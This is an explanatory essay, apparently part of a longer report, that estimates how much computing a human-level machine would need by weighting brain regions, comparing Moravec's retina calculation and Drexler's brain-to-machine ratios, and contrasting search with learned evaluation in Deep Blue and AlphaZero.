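Nobody can directly measure how much computing a brain region does, so it has to be estimated from the region's share of neurons, synapses, mass or energy. These measures give very different answers, and the right one depends on how C was derived. The main part of Carlsmith's estimate counts spikes arriving at synapses, so it should be weighted by synapses and how active they are. The computing needed to work out when each neuron fires should be weighted by neurons, and the limit from Landauer's principle should be weighted by energy.

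### The cerebellum

The choice of weight matters most for the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. By the standard count, it contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, or 80%. The cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain's two hemispheres, has about 16 billion, or 19%, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review. The rest of the brain has about 1 billion. If every neuron counted equally and a machine could do without the cerebellum, s would be 0.2.

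These counts are less certain than their wide use suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the figure of 86 billion neurons comes from only four brains, all from men. With so few brains, the 95% confidence interval for the average is about 73 to 99 billion. The only other count of whole brains he found used the same method on five women's brains and gives an interval of 61 to 73 billion. He found no clear explanation for the difference. Counts of the cortex also vary, with averages of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion in three studies. But even the most extreme combinations, 10 billion out of 99 billion and 21 billion out of 61 billion, put the cortex's share between 10% and 34%, so most neurons are outside the cortex whichever count is right.

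Counting synapses instead of neurons almost reverses the result. Nearly all the cerebellum's neurons are granule cells, which receive only four or five inputs each, while a large cell in the cortex receives thousands. Most of the cerebellum's synapses are on its Purkinje cells. Textbook figures of 15 to 30 million Purkinje cells, with 100,000 to 200,000 synapses each, give the cerebellum roughly 2 to 6 trillion synapses. That is 2% to 6% of the low estimate of 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. The cerebellum's share of spikes could be higher or lower, depending on how active these synapses are.

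Leaving out the cerebellum greatly reduces the high estimate of 10¹⁵ synapses, which assumes that every neuron has as many synapses as a large cortical cell. At 10,000 synapses for each of 86 billion neurons, the total falls from 8.6 × 10¹⁴ to 1.7 × 10¹⁴. Most of the synapses removed never existed, because the estimate gives neurons in the cerebellum far more than they have.

The cerebellum is also a small part of the brain by mass. The cortex makes up 84% of the brain's mass, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, a review of human brain evolution, so the cerebellum can be at most 16%. If every gram of brain used energy at the same rate, the cerebellum's share of energy would about equal its share of mass. Rates do differ between tissues, but the cerebellum would have to use about 20 times as much energy per gram as the rest of the brain for its share of energy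 to match its share of neurons.

| Weight | Cerebellum's share | s without the cerebellum | Reduction in hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 80% | 0.2 | 5 times |
| Mass | At most 16% | At least 0.84 | At most 1.2 times |
| Energy, if proportional to mass | At most 16% | At least 0.84 | At most 1.2 times |
| Synapses | 2% to 6% | 0.94 to 0.98 | At most 1.1 times |

Carlsmith's method can also give a value in between, because working out when neurons fire may take as much computing as the synapses do. If firing and synapses each take half the computing, and every neuron's firing takes the same amount, the cerebellum's share is about 42%, and s without it is 0.58. But a granule cell with four inputs probably needs a much simpler model than a cortical cell with thousands, which would lower the cerebellum's share.

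### Vision, movement, smell and the brainstem

According to Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the visual cortex takes up about 18% of the neocortex, which is nearly all of the cerebral cortex. If the cortex does almost all the brain's computing, a machine that needed no vision would have an s of 0.82. Leaving out only the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, would save less, because it has about a billion neurons, or 6% of the cortex's total.

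Suppose the areas for movement and touch together take up as much of the cortex as vision does, which is a generous estimate. Leaving out all three lowers s to 0.64. Byrnes gives smell as an example of processing that a machine could skip, but smell takes up far less of the human brain than vision. Leaving out the brainstem, which controls breathing and heartbeat, would remove at most about 1% of the brain's neurons, because it shares the remaining billion with several other structures. The brainstem also keeps the cortex awake, so a machine might need a substitute for that part of its job.

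### People with missing brain tissue

In all the well-studied cases, people born without a cerebellum had problems with movement, such as late walking and slurred speech. There were also cognitive problems, including late language, descriptions of low intelligence and poor results in education. *Small but Mighty* (2024), a review of misunderstandings about the cerebellum, describes these cases and calls the popular story that such people move and think normally a "neuromyth".

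Evidence from people born with little or no cerebellum is limited because the condition is extremely rare and many of them die young. The case study *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* (2022) says that the data from living patients are few and inconsistent, and that most people with the condition have small remnants of a cerebellum. *Consensus Paper*, a joint review of how the cerebellum develops, reports that almost everyone with an underdeveloped cerebellum has cognitive and motor impairments.

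Some people with a malformed cerebellum can still do a good deal. *Case Report* describes a Japanese woman whose doctors discovered the malformation during a checkup when she was 65. She had a mild intellectual disability, but had finished junior high school and worked in factories. Her IQ was 70 when her doctors tested it, but her memory and attention had begun to fail the year before, so it may once have been higher.

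These impairments don't prove that a healthy adult uses the cerebellum to think. Whatever stops it from growing often also harms other parts of the brain. A child who walks and talks late also misses experiences that other children learn from.

Similar evidence comes from surgery that removes or disconnects one hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy, usually in a child. Many of these children can walk, talk and go to school afterwards, but they generally lose fine control of one hand and sight in half of their visual field. Shiller (2026) asserts in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* that people born with only one hemisphere function normally, but this is a passing claim in a forecast of how many AI systems with mind-like traits will exist, not a clinical finding.

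When part of a young brain is missing, the remaining tissue can take over some of its work. This makes it hard to tell what the missing part does in other people, but is less of a problem for estimating s. If someone with one hemisphere did a competent adult's intellectual work, half a brain would be enough for that work, even if most people use both halves for it. A few well-documented people like this would be strong evidence that s is at most 0.5. Surgical patients rarely provide such evidence, because most have had years of seizures and many have lasting disabilities. Their difficulties don't show that s is higher, since a machine would not have had their illness.

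### Elephants, crows and flies

According to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, an elephant has about 251 billion neurons, nearly three times as many as a person. But 97% of them are in the cerebellum and only 5.6 billion are in the cortex, about a third of the human number. Since people are considered more intelligent than elephants, these counts suggest that extra neurons in the cerebellum add little to the abilities people usually mean by intelligence. However, this compares only two species, whose brains differ in many other ways.

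Counting neurons in the cortex doesn't work across all animals either. Crows make tools and solve new problems with very roughly two billion neurons in the whole brain and no layered cortex like a mammal's. In 2018 Paul Christiano, whom Byrnes quotes, suggested that cheap AIs not much more sophisticated than crows could do a significant part of human intellectual work. He also thought it conceivable that an AI only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would outdo people at them, though he stressed that nobody knows how hard science is. Crows don't show that a brain their size can do a competent adult's job, so we can't use them to establish a value for s.

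A fruit fly has fewer than 200,000 neurons, yet it can navigate by smell, perform aerobatics, court and fight. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, calculate that the human prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and decisions, has enough neurons for 5,000 flies. They ask why it can't do even a few tasks at once.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister estimate that people's senses take in about 10⁹ bits of information a second and that their behaviour uses about 10. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options.

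An expert typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist works at about 10 bits a second. A competitor in blindfolded Rubik's cube solving studies the cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor takes in 65 bits, or about 12 a second. Estimates for other activities range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so 10 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. By contrast, each of the six million colour-sensing cells in one eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, so together they can transmit 1.6 billion.

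Zheng and Meister divide the brain into an "outer" part, which handles the huge flow of data from the senses and to the muscles, and an "inner" part, which uses a few bits of it to make decisions. They can explain why the outer brain needs so many neurons, but not why the inner brain does. The primary visual cortex analyses an image in about 10,000 parallel modules. The prefrontal cortex has about as many neurons as the primary visual cortex, yet researchers often describe the activity they record there with two or three variables. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce many features of the simple decisions that monkeys make in experiments. AlexNet, an artificial neural network, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories using 650,000 artificial neurons, which is the number of biological neurons in a few square millimetres of cortex.

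The rate at which people produce information doesn't measure how much computing they do, so these figures don't show that thinking needs only a hundred-millionth of the brain. A computer that works all day to find out whether an enormous number is prime produces one bit. Zheng and Meister suggest that the inner brain may need billions of neurons to switch between thousands of small tasks a day (making tea involves 45), each with its own flow of data from the senses to the muscles. They also suspect that the prefrontal cortex looks simple in experiments because the animals are doing simple things.

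The figure of 10 bits also leaves out a lot of what the body does. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), an article on brain–computer interfaces, explains that the figure includes only differences that change the outcome of a task. It counts which key a typist presses, but not how hard. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. Including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", he said, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks.

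Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski developed this objection in a published comment. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports their claim that the unconscious control of movement engages most of the brain's neurons. If so, that supports a low s, because most neurons take part in work that a machine without a body could skip. But the same neurons might also take part in thinking. And since most neurons are in the cerebellum, the claim could be true even if movement accounts for only a small share of the brain's synapses.

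Zheng and Meister make a stronger claim about memory. They estimate that the brain's synapses could hold about 50 terabytes. Someone who learned at 10 bits a second for 100 years without sleeping would acquire less than 4 gigabytes, and the human genome would add at most 0.8 gigabytes. On these figures, the brain could store about 10,000 times as much as it ever needs to, and the total it needs is close to Byrnes's first estimate of 10 gigabytes. But the calculation holds only if people learn nothing substantial from the sensory data that never reaches awareness. Zheng and Meister say they know of no convincing account of how people could, but this doesn't show that they don't. The spare synapses may also be doing calculations, so the result is weak evidence of how much computing a machine could save.

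### Whether thought depends on the senses and the cerebellum

The cerebellum seems to do more than control movement. Zheng and Meister note that parts of it are dedicated to cognition and exchange signals with the prefrontal cortex instead of the motor cortex. People born without a cerebellum also develop language late. Together, these findings make it hard to justify an n of 0 for the human cerebellum.

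A machine might still be able to leave out the cerebellum, even if human thinking depends on it. Byrnes thinks the whole cerebellum is a workaround for how slowly signals travel between neurons. Signals travel far faster in a computer chip, so a machine could have an n of 0 for the cerebellum. The clinical cases can't test Byrnes's theory, because all the patients have slow neurons.

People also use vision and spatial imagery to reason. Memory champions often imagine walking through a familiar neighbourhood and leaving the items they want to remember along the route. But people can learn much about the visible world without seeing it. Xie and Alanwar cite research showing that people born blind learn from language what animals look like, and agree with sighted people on most points except colour. So a competent adult doesn't need sight, but may still need the brain tissue that sighted people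 use for it, because a blind person's brain can use visual cortex for other things.

The language areas show why s depends on the work a machine is meant to do. Xie and Alanwar report that people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language, can still do arithmetic and algebra and reason about other people's minds. A machine that only had to think might not need these areas. But most intellectual work involves reading and writing, so a human-level system would need them. An architect's work also requires some vision, though a translator's doesn't.

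Another objection is that a mind may need perception early in life to learn. Zheng and Meister argue that early visual experience teaches the brain very little, citing experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, so their brains learned at most log₂(180/40) bits, or about two. This calculation covers only the angles of lines. A child also uses sight to learn what objects are and how they behave, which must take far more than two bits. But if a system needs perception only while it learns, perception adds to its training compute, and the finished system could run without it. Perception would still count towards s for a system that has to keep learning new jobs by watching.

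### How much difference the share makes

Byrnes guesses that leaving out irrelevant processing would roughly halve the computing needed. He also thinks the brain is probably not well designed for science, because people have evolved very little since science began, and he expects a larger but uncertain reduction from this. Shiller thinks the necessary part of a brain could be smaller by a factor of ten or more.

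Both figures can come from the same anatomy, depending on whether we count synapses or neurons. Without the cerebellum and the cortical areas for vision, touch and movement, s is about 0.6 by synapse count, a 1.6-fold saving, and about 0.13 by neuron count, a nearly eightfold saving. Byrnes's figure fits the evidence better because synapses are the better weight for an estimate of C based mainly on spikes at synapses. Using one hemisphere would also give only a twofold saving. Most of a tenfold saving would have to come from removing much of what remains or from designing it better. Better design, including a better fit to science, makes a program more efficient than the brain, so it belongs in e. Including it in s as well would count the same saving twice.

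Neither saving is large compared with the uncertainty in C. Halving the brain lowers an estimate by log₁₀ 2, or 0.3 orders of magnitude, and a tenfold cut lowers it by one. Carlsmith's range for C spans four orders of magnitude, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and an s of 0.5 shifts it to between 5 × 10¹² and 5 × 10¹⁶. The saving affects whether a machine is fast enough only if the machine is already close. For example, if e is 1 and C is 2 × 10¹⁴, a V100 at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is too slow to run the whole brain's work but just fast enough for half of it. If computing power doubles every two years, as Zheng and Meister assume, machines will meet the requirement two years sooner if it is halved, and less than seven years sooner if it is cut tenfold. Moving from the high end of Carlsmith's range to the low end makes a difference of about 27 years.

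## Comparing brain and machine on the same narrow task

Estimates based on spikes and synapses depend on a judgement about how much of a neuron's detail a machine can leave out. Another approach, which Carlsmith calls the functional method, ignores neurons. It starts with a task that a machine does about as well as some part of the brain, takes the computing the machine uses for it, and scales that figure up to the whole brain.

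The result is the computing a machine would need for all of the brain's work if programs did the rest as efficiently as they do the task in the comparison. It is not quite the C in the condition M × e ≥ s × C, because it already includes the efficiency of programs. Anyone who uses it as C should therefore set e to 1.

### Moravec's retina calculation

The best-known example comes from Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Moravec chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understand it unusually well and because robots need programs that do a similar job.

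The retina sends its output to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre carries signals about edges or movement in one patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images a second. Robot-vision programs of the time needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 images a second = 10⁹ instructions a second.

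Moravec put the brain's volume at 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times the retina's. Multiplying his estimate of the retina's computing speed by 100,000 gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. If an instruction counts as one FLOP, that is the peak speed of a single V100 GPU.

The multiplication by 100,000 is the weakest step. Moravec describes a retina less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. At a full square centimetre, its volume would be 0.05 cubic centimetres, and the brain would be 30,000 times as large. Standard anatomical figures put the human retina's area at about 11 square centimetres, which reduces the factor to about 2,700 at the same thickness. Scaling by neurons gives a factor of only 1,000, since Moravec counts 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain. That would lower the estimate to 10¹². In *Robot Predictions Evolution*,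 he recalls scaling by neurons in the 1980s and getting 10¹³. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, which repeats the calculation with slightly different dimensions, calls the step to the whole brain "a risky extrapolation".

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, about 1/30 of that estimate. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at 1/30 efficiency. But Moravec had no separate evidence for that efficiency, and 1/3 or 1/3,000 would have been about as easy to believe, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

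The calculation also assumes that detecting edges and movement is all the retina does. Researchers have since trained deep neural networks to predict how cells in the retina respond, and Carlsmith reports that some estimates based on these networks are higher. Moravec's figure for the brain rises in proportion to his figure for the retina, so if imitating the retina took 1,000 times as much computing as his edge detectors, the brain figure would rise from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷.

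Carlsmith treats these higher estimates as very weak evidence. The retina differs from the rest of the brain, and at least some prominent kinds of processing in dendrites don't happen there. A network that predicts the firing of individual cells may also do more computation than vision requires. Scaling up the network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate a cortical neuron had the same problem, among others.

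### Drexler's ratio

By the late 2010s, neural networks came close to human quality on tasks that use much more of the brain than the retina. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, used three of them to compare the brain with a machine that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or one petaFLOP/s. Such a machine cost about $150,000 in 2017. The comparison needs two fractions:

- f₁ is the share of the machine that the task takes at human speed.
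- f₂ is the share of the brain's activity that the same task would take.

The ratio R = f₂/f₁ is the number of brains the machine equals. If a task takes 10% of the brain (f₂) but only 1% of the machine (f₁), the machine could do ten times as much of it as a whole brain could, so R is 10. Since f₁ is a fraction of the machine's computing and f₂ is a fraction of the brain's neural activity, R can be calculated without converting spikes to FLOP.

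For images, Drexler used Google's Inception network, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as well as people do. It needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to process ten images a second, so f₁ is 10⁻⁵. The visual cortex makes up more than 10% of the brain, and Drexler assumed that Inception's task would take about 1% of the visual cortex, so f₂ is 10⁻³ and R is 100.

Deep Speech 2, a system from the Chinese company Baidu, transcribes English and Mandarin about as accurately as people do. It needs about 10⁹ FLOP/s to keep up with a speaker, so f₁ is 10⁻⁶. Drexler estimated that the areas that handle sound and meaning in this task make up over 1% of the brain, and he assumed that transcription would use a tenth of them. So f₂ is again 10⁻³, and R is 1,000.

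Google's translation system needs about 10¹¹ FLOP/s to translate one sentence per second, so f₁ is 10⁻⁴. Drexler thought a human translator might plausibly use as much as 1% of the brain's activity on vocabulary, syntax and idiom, leaving aside broader understanding of the text. That makes f₂ 10⁻², so R is 100.

| Task | f₁ | f₂ | R | Implied figure for the brain | R falls to 1 if the task takes only |
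|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising images | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 100 | 10¹³ FLOP/s | 0.01% of the visual cortex |
| Transcribing speech | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 10¹² FLOP/s | 0.01% of the areas for sound and meaning |
| Translating | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 100 | 10¹³ FLOP/s | 0.01% of the whole brain's activity |

The implied figures (10¹⁵ divided by R) are at or below the bottom of Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Drexler restated Moravec's result as an R of about 10, but argued that R should be over 100 because a working retina is probably more active than the same volume of average brain tissue. He concluded that a petaFLOP/s machine probably has at least the brain's raw capacity.

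### How much the brain's share could change the answer

An obvious objection is that f₂ is a judgement rather than a measurement, because no part of the brain does exactly what Inception does. Even the early stages of vision receive feedback from higher areas, and Drexler accepts that it is hard to say how much of this activity belongs to the task. He invites readers to choose their own values for f₂, using neuroscience, introspection and personal judgement.

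Drexler argues that f₂ can be given upper and lower limits even if nobody can measure it. The visual cortex uses much of its resources to extract features from images, as networks like Inception do. Drexler thinks it would be hard to argue that the early part of this work takes more than a tenth of the brain or less than a thousandth. He uses the lower limit, a thousandth, as f₂ for images.

The last column of the table shows how wrong he would have to be. Vision takes up about 18% of the cortex, which has 16 billion neurons, so 0.01% of the visual cortex is about 290,000 neurons, or two to three square millimetres of tissue. For R to be 1, a patch that small would have to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, ten times a second, about as well as a person. That seems unlikely, though nobody has tested it.

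But f₁ can change too. By Carlsmith's figures, ResNet-152, another image network, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP per image, ten times as much as Inception. At ten images a second, R falls from 100 to 10. If recognising images also takes only a tenth of the brain activity Drexler supposed, R falls to 1. A hundredfold error in f₂ alone is hard to believe, but tenfold errors in both fractions are much less surprising.

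The three cases also support one another less than three separate measurements would, because Drexler chose every f₂ himself, in round numbers, and a tendency to guess too high would affect them all. Carlsmith considered estimates based on the visual cortex but took them only as weak evidence that his own range isn't much too low, because he was unsure what the visual cortex does and how much computing it would take to reproduce all of it.

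### Language models

In 2023, Drexler reviewed his report and judged that language models had strengthened this conclusion by extending the comparison to more obviously cognitive tasks. He conceded that his method combines several fuzzy comparisons into one number, but still thought the result was robust.

The companies with the strongest models mostly don't publish the models' sizes, but DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the size of its V3 model in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so each token takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. At ten tokens a second, f₁ is 7.4 × 10⁻⁴. If writing the same text takes a tenth of the brain's activity, R is about 135. If it takes a hundredth, R is about 14. R falls to 1 only if it takes about 0.07%.

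This calculation assumes that the model writes as well as the person and that the machine runs at its peak speed. It also leaves out the computation that relates each token to earlier text. The assumption of peak speed can make a large difference. A processor that does 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and reads 10¹² bytes a second from memory needs 0.7 milliseconds for the arithmetic of one token, but 37 milliseconds to read the active parameters at one byte each. In a single conversation, it would spend about 98% of its time waiting on memory reads. If f₁ measured how long the task occupies the machine, it would be about 50 times as large, and an R of 135 would fall to about 3. Drexler argues that his ratios roughly account for limits on memory speed, because they compare similar machines doing similar tasks. That works only if the task and the machine's full capacity are limited in the same way. Running many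 conversations together removes much of the waiting, so the higher R is a better guide to a large shared system than to a machine running one mind.

Models that write out long reasoning before they answer need many more tokens. If V3 had to write 100 tokens of reasoning for each token of its reply, it would need about 7.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s to produce ten reply tokens per second, and with f₂ at a tenth, R would be only 1.3. But people answer hard questions much more slowly than that. If a person takes an hour to write a 500-word answer, or about 700 tokens, the model has an hour to write its 70,000. It then needs only 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s on average, and R is about 70. For R to fall to 1, the model would have to use about five million tokens to match an hour of the person's work. A program that tries many approaches to a difficult problem could use that many.

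### One comparison, two unknowns

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes compares GPT-3 with a tenth of the cortex, using figures similar to Drexler's. Drexler compared tasks to estimate the brain's capacity, while Byrnes assumed a capacity of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and compared tasks to find out whether GPT-3 or the brain does more thinking per FLOP.

Byrnes counted the computation for corrections made in training, which a finished system doesn't need. Without it, GPT-3 uses 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, or 1.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s if it produces one token for each 0.3-second thought. Byrnes's figure for a tenth of the cortex is 10¹³ FLOP/s, so GPT-3 would be about nine times as efficient.

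The same numbers also give an estimate of C if we assume that GPT-3 is exactly as efficient as the brain and that a tenth of the cortex does about a tenth of the brain's computing. The whole brain then needs only 1.2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which makes Drexler's R about 86. But a single comparison can't establish both the brain's capacity and the program's efficiency, because a brain with more capacity that used it less efficiently would produce the same result.

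This makes high estimates of C harder to defend. If the brain's capacity were 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, GPT-3 would be about 9,000 times as efficient as the brain at the work they share. Anyone who accepts that estimate has to believe either that artificial networks are enormously more efficient than the brain, or that the brain's language areas do far more than GPT-3 does. The second is quite possible. Byrnes himself thinks the most important human advantage over AI is the ability to work out how to do unfamiliar tasks, which a comparison on familiar tasks doesn't measure.

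### Tasks outside the comparison

Drexler could compare only tasks that machines already did well, and machines may have learned those first because they need little computing. Chess shows how misleading such a task can be. In 2018 Paul Christiano said that a brain much smaller than an insect's could play chess far better than a person, though people once expected the game to need much of human intelligence. Byrnes found this plausible because he thinks a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play at a superhuman level, and a honey bee has about a billion synapses.

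Calculating R from chess might give an enormous number, mostly because human brains are badly suited to chess. Introspection would make the error worse, since the game feels as if it takes the whole mind. Vision is a fairer test, because evolution had a very long time to make it efficient. Drexler reports that Moravec chose the retina partly for this reason, expecting both the retina and robot-vision programs to be efficient in their own ways. Translation is a less natural task for a brain, so its R of 100 may reflect the brain's inefficiency at translating more than the brain's capacity.

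Even a few expensive abilities could change the total. The number of petaFLOP/s machines needed to do all the brain's work is

share₁/R₁ + share₂/R₂ + …

where each share is the part of the brain's activity that one kind of work takes. Suppose that perception and routine language take 90% of the brain's activity, with an R of 100, and that open-ended reasoning takes 10%, with an R of 0.1. The total is 0.009 + 1, so the machine is only just equal to one brain, and nearly all its capacity goes to reasoning. Drexler argues that machines could fall short of the brain only if a wide range of substantial tasks took an implausibly small share of its activity. That answers the worry that he overestimated f₂ for those tasks, but not the worry that other tasks have a much lower R.

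Neuroscience has a similar problem, because simple models have had more success with cells near the senses and muscles than with cells deep in the cortex. Carlsmith warns against inferring that simple models will work everywhere, since the remaining cells may be the ones they can't capture. He also offers a less worrying explanation, that researchers can more easily identify and control the inputs and outputs of cells near the senses and muscles. Similarly, AI developers can score a transcript against a correct version but often can't score an original idea that way, so reasoning may have come later because it was harder to train, not because it takes more computing to run. The language-model figures give some support to this view, since a system that writes about almost any subject still has an R well above 1 under most of the assumptions above.

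### Equal scores and unequal abilities

A network can match people's scores on a test and still be worse at the task in ordinary conditions. Image networks, for instance, can mislabel a photograph after changes too small for a person to notice. Drexler acknowledges that the networks he used generalise poorly and need enormous amounts of training data. He says his comparison covers only how fast they learn and work. He also lists differences between Inception and human sight in field of view, resolution and effective frame rate.

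His method allows for this because f₂ represents how much brain activity it would take to do the machine's task at the machine's level. A network that sees less well than a person therefore calls for a smaller f₂, which is why he matched Inception to 1% of the visual cortex instead of all of it. But this makes f₂ even harder to check, because no real brain does such a limited version of vision on its own.

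Alternatively, we could raise f₁ to account for the computation that a network as reliable as a person would need. Nobody knows how large that increase would be. f₁ would stay the same if better training alone could make Inception as reliable as human sight, but the machine's advantage on images would disappear if it took a network 100 times as large.

Drexler also left the formation of long-term memories out of f₂. A system that learned continually by gradient descent would need about three times as much computing as one that ran without learning, which would lower an R of 100 to about 33. He expects software with broad human-level abilities to learn from single examples, as people can, and therefore to need less training than the networks he studied. But nobody had found methods for learning this way when he wrote, so his prediction can't show how much computing they will need.

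## Search and learned evaluation in chess and Go

Games are a good place to compare software with hardware because every game has a clear result and anyone can count the positions a program examines. A program can choose its move by search or by learned evaluation, in which a trained network judges a position or move directly. Search happens during play, whereas most of the computing for learned evaluation happens earlier, in training. Nearly all the strongest programs use both.

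### How a program looks ahead

Claude Shannon outlined the basic design of a chess program in 1949. The program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies, and so on to a chosen depth. It gives each final position a score, such as how many pawns it is ahead, and works backwards. At its own turns it takes the move with the highest score, and at the opponent's turns it assumes the opponent will choose the move with the lowest. This procedure is called minimax.

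A chess player has about 30 legal moves at each turn, so a program that looks 12 plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player) would have to examine 30¹², or about 5 × 10¹⁷, positions. But it doesn't need to examine every reply to a bad move, because one refutation is enough to reject it. Alpha-beta pruning uses this fact to reduce the number to about 2 × 30⁶, or 1.5 × 10⁹, if the program always tries the best moves first. At 200 million positions a second, the full search would take 84 years and the pruned search about seven seconds.

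A second improvement, quiescence search, follows captures until the position settles, so the program doesn't stop in the middle of an exchange of pieces, when the score is misleading. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search played as well as one without it that looked four plies deeper. Four more plies can multiply the number of positions by 1,000, while quiescence search multiplies it by only two to four. Quiescence search therefore improved play as much as up to a few hundred times more hardware would have.

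### Deep Blue

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chips designed only for chess. According to Hsu, who designed the chips, it examined about 200 million positions a second, or close to 40 billion per move. It normally looked about 12 plies ahead but followed forcing lines to about 40.

Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue did the work of up to 8 × 10¹² instructions a second. That upper figure is more than twice the one Moravec used when he compared Deep Blue with Kasparov's brain.

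Deep Blue's evaluation contained a lot of chess knowledge, which descriptions of the machine as pure calculation leave out. An earlier version was tied with Kasparov after four games in 1996, but he then found its weaknesses and won the last two. For the rematch, Hsu's team put as much chess knowledge as possible on the chips and made speed the second priority. They could also change the weight of each feature between games. Hsu thought more programming could have made the machine two to four times as fast, but the team spent that effort on chess knowledge instead.

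### AlphaZero

This approach worked badly for Go. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that nobody found good rules for judging Go positions, so programs had to learn to judge them from games. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned this way by playing only against itself, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

AlphaZero's network takes in a position and gives two outputs. One is a probability for each possible move, and the other is a value, which estimates the result of the game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how both outputs guide a Monte Carlo tree search. Each pass, or simulation, starts at the current position and follows moves until it reaches a position the network has not yet judged. At each step, the program takes the move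 with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average value found after that move so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has visited the position, and c controls how widely the search explores. After 100 visits, an untried move with a probability of 0.3 gets a bonus of 3c, while one with a probability of 0.001 gets only 0.01c. The program therefore spends almost no time on moves that look bad. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network judges it once, and the program adds the value to the averages along the path. At the end, it plays the move it has tried most often.

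In training, the network starts with random parameters and plays both sides of every game with the help of search. The program then adjusts the network so that its value estimates come closer to the game's actual result and its move probabilities come closer to how often the search tried each move. The network learns to reach in one step some of the conclusions that previously took hundreds of steps of search, so the next round of search starts from better judgements.

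In the final evaluation, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish 8, the 2016 computer chess champion, which used alpha-beta search and evaluation rules written by people. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports that AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions a second, and Stockfish 60 million. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told VentureBeat that a human grandmaster probably looks at only about 100 positions per decision. At three minutes a move, AlphaZero looked at about 11 million, so it was still far from playing the way people do.

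### Whether learned evaluation saved computing

AlphaZero needed a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish, but each position took far more arithmetic. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, give its network 27.6 million parameters. The network is convolutional, which means that it applies the same parameters at each of the 64 squares. At 2 FLOP per parameter each time, one evaluation takes about

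27.6 million × 64 × 2 = 3.5 × 10⁹ FLOP.

At 60,000 positions a second, this comes to 2.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The estimate is plausible because AlphaZero ran on four of Google's first AI chips, called TPUs, which have a combined peak of about 3.7 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores. If each core carried out about 3 billion instructions per second, the total was about 1.3 × 10¹¹ instructions per second, or about 2,200 per position. By this estimate, AlphaZero did about 1.6 million times as much work per position and about 1,600 times as much per second.

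AlphaZero was also the stronger player, so a fairer comparison is at equal strength. It still beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, according to Silver and colleagues. Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as long as AlphaZero, according to Chess.com's report *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*. The two would therefore be equally strong with Stockfish given somewhere between 10 and 30 times as long. AlphaZero would then examine fewer positions than Stockfish but still do roughly 50 to 160 times as many operations.

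The answer is different if we count money instead of operations. TPUs do simple arithmetic cheaply because they perform huge numbers of identical multiplications at once, while Stockfish's instructions depend on one another and need a general-purpose processor. AlphaZero's machine had as many ordinary cores as Stockfish's, plus the four TPUs. Even if the TPUs doubled the machine's price, AlphaZero could match Stockfish at a fifth to a fifteenth of the hardware cost per move.

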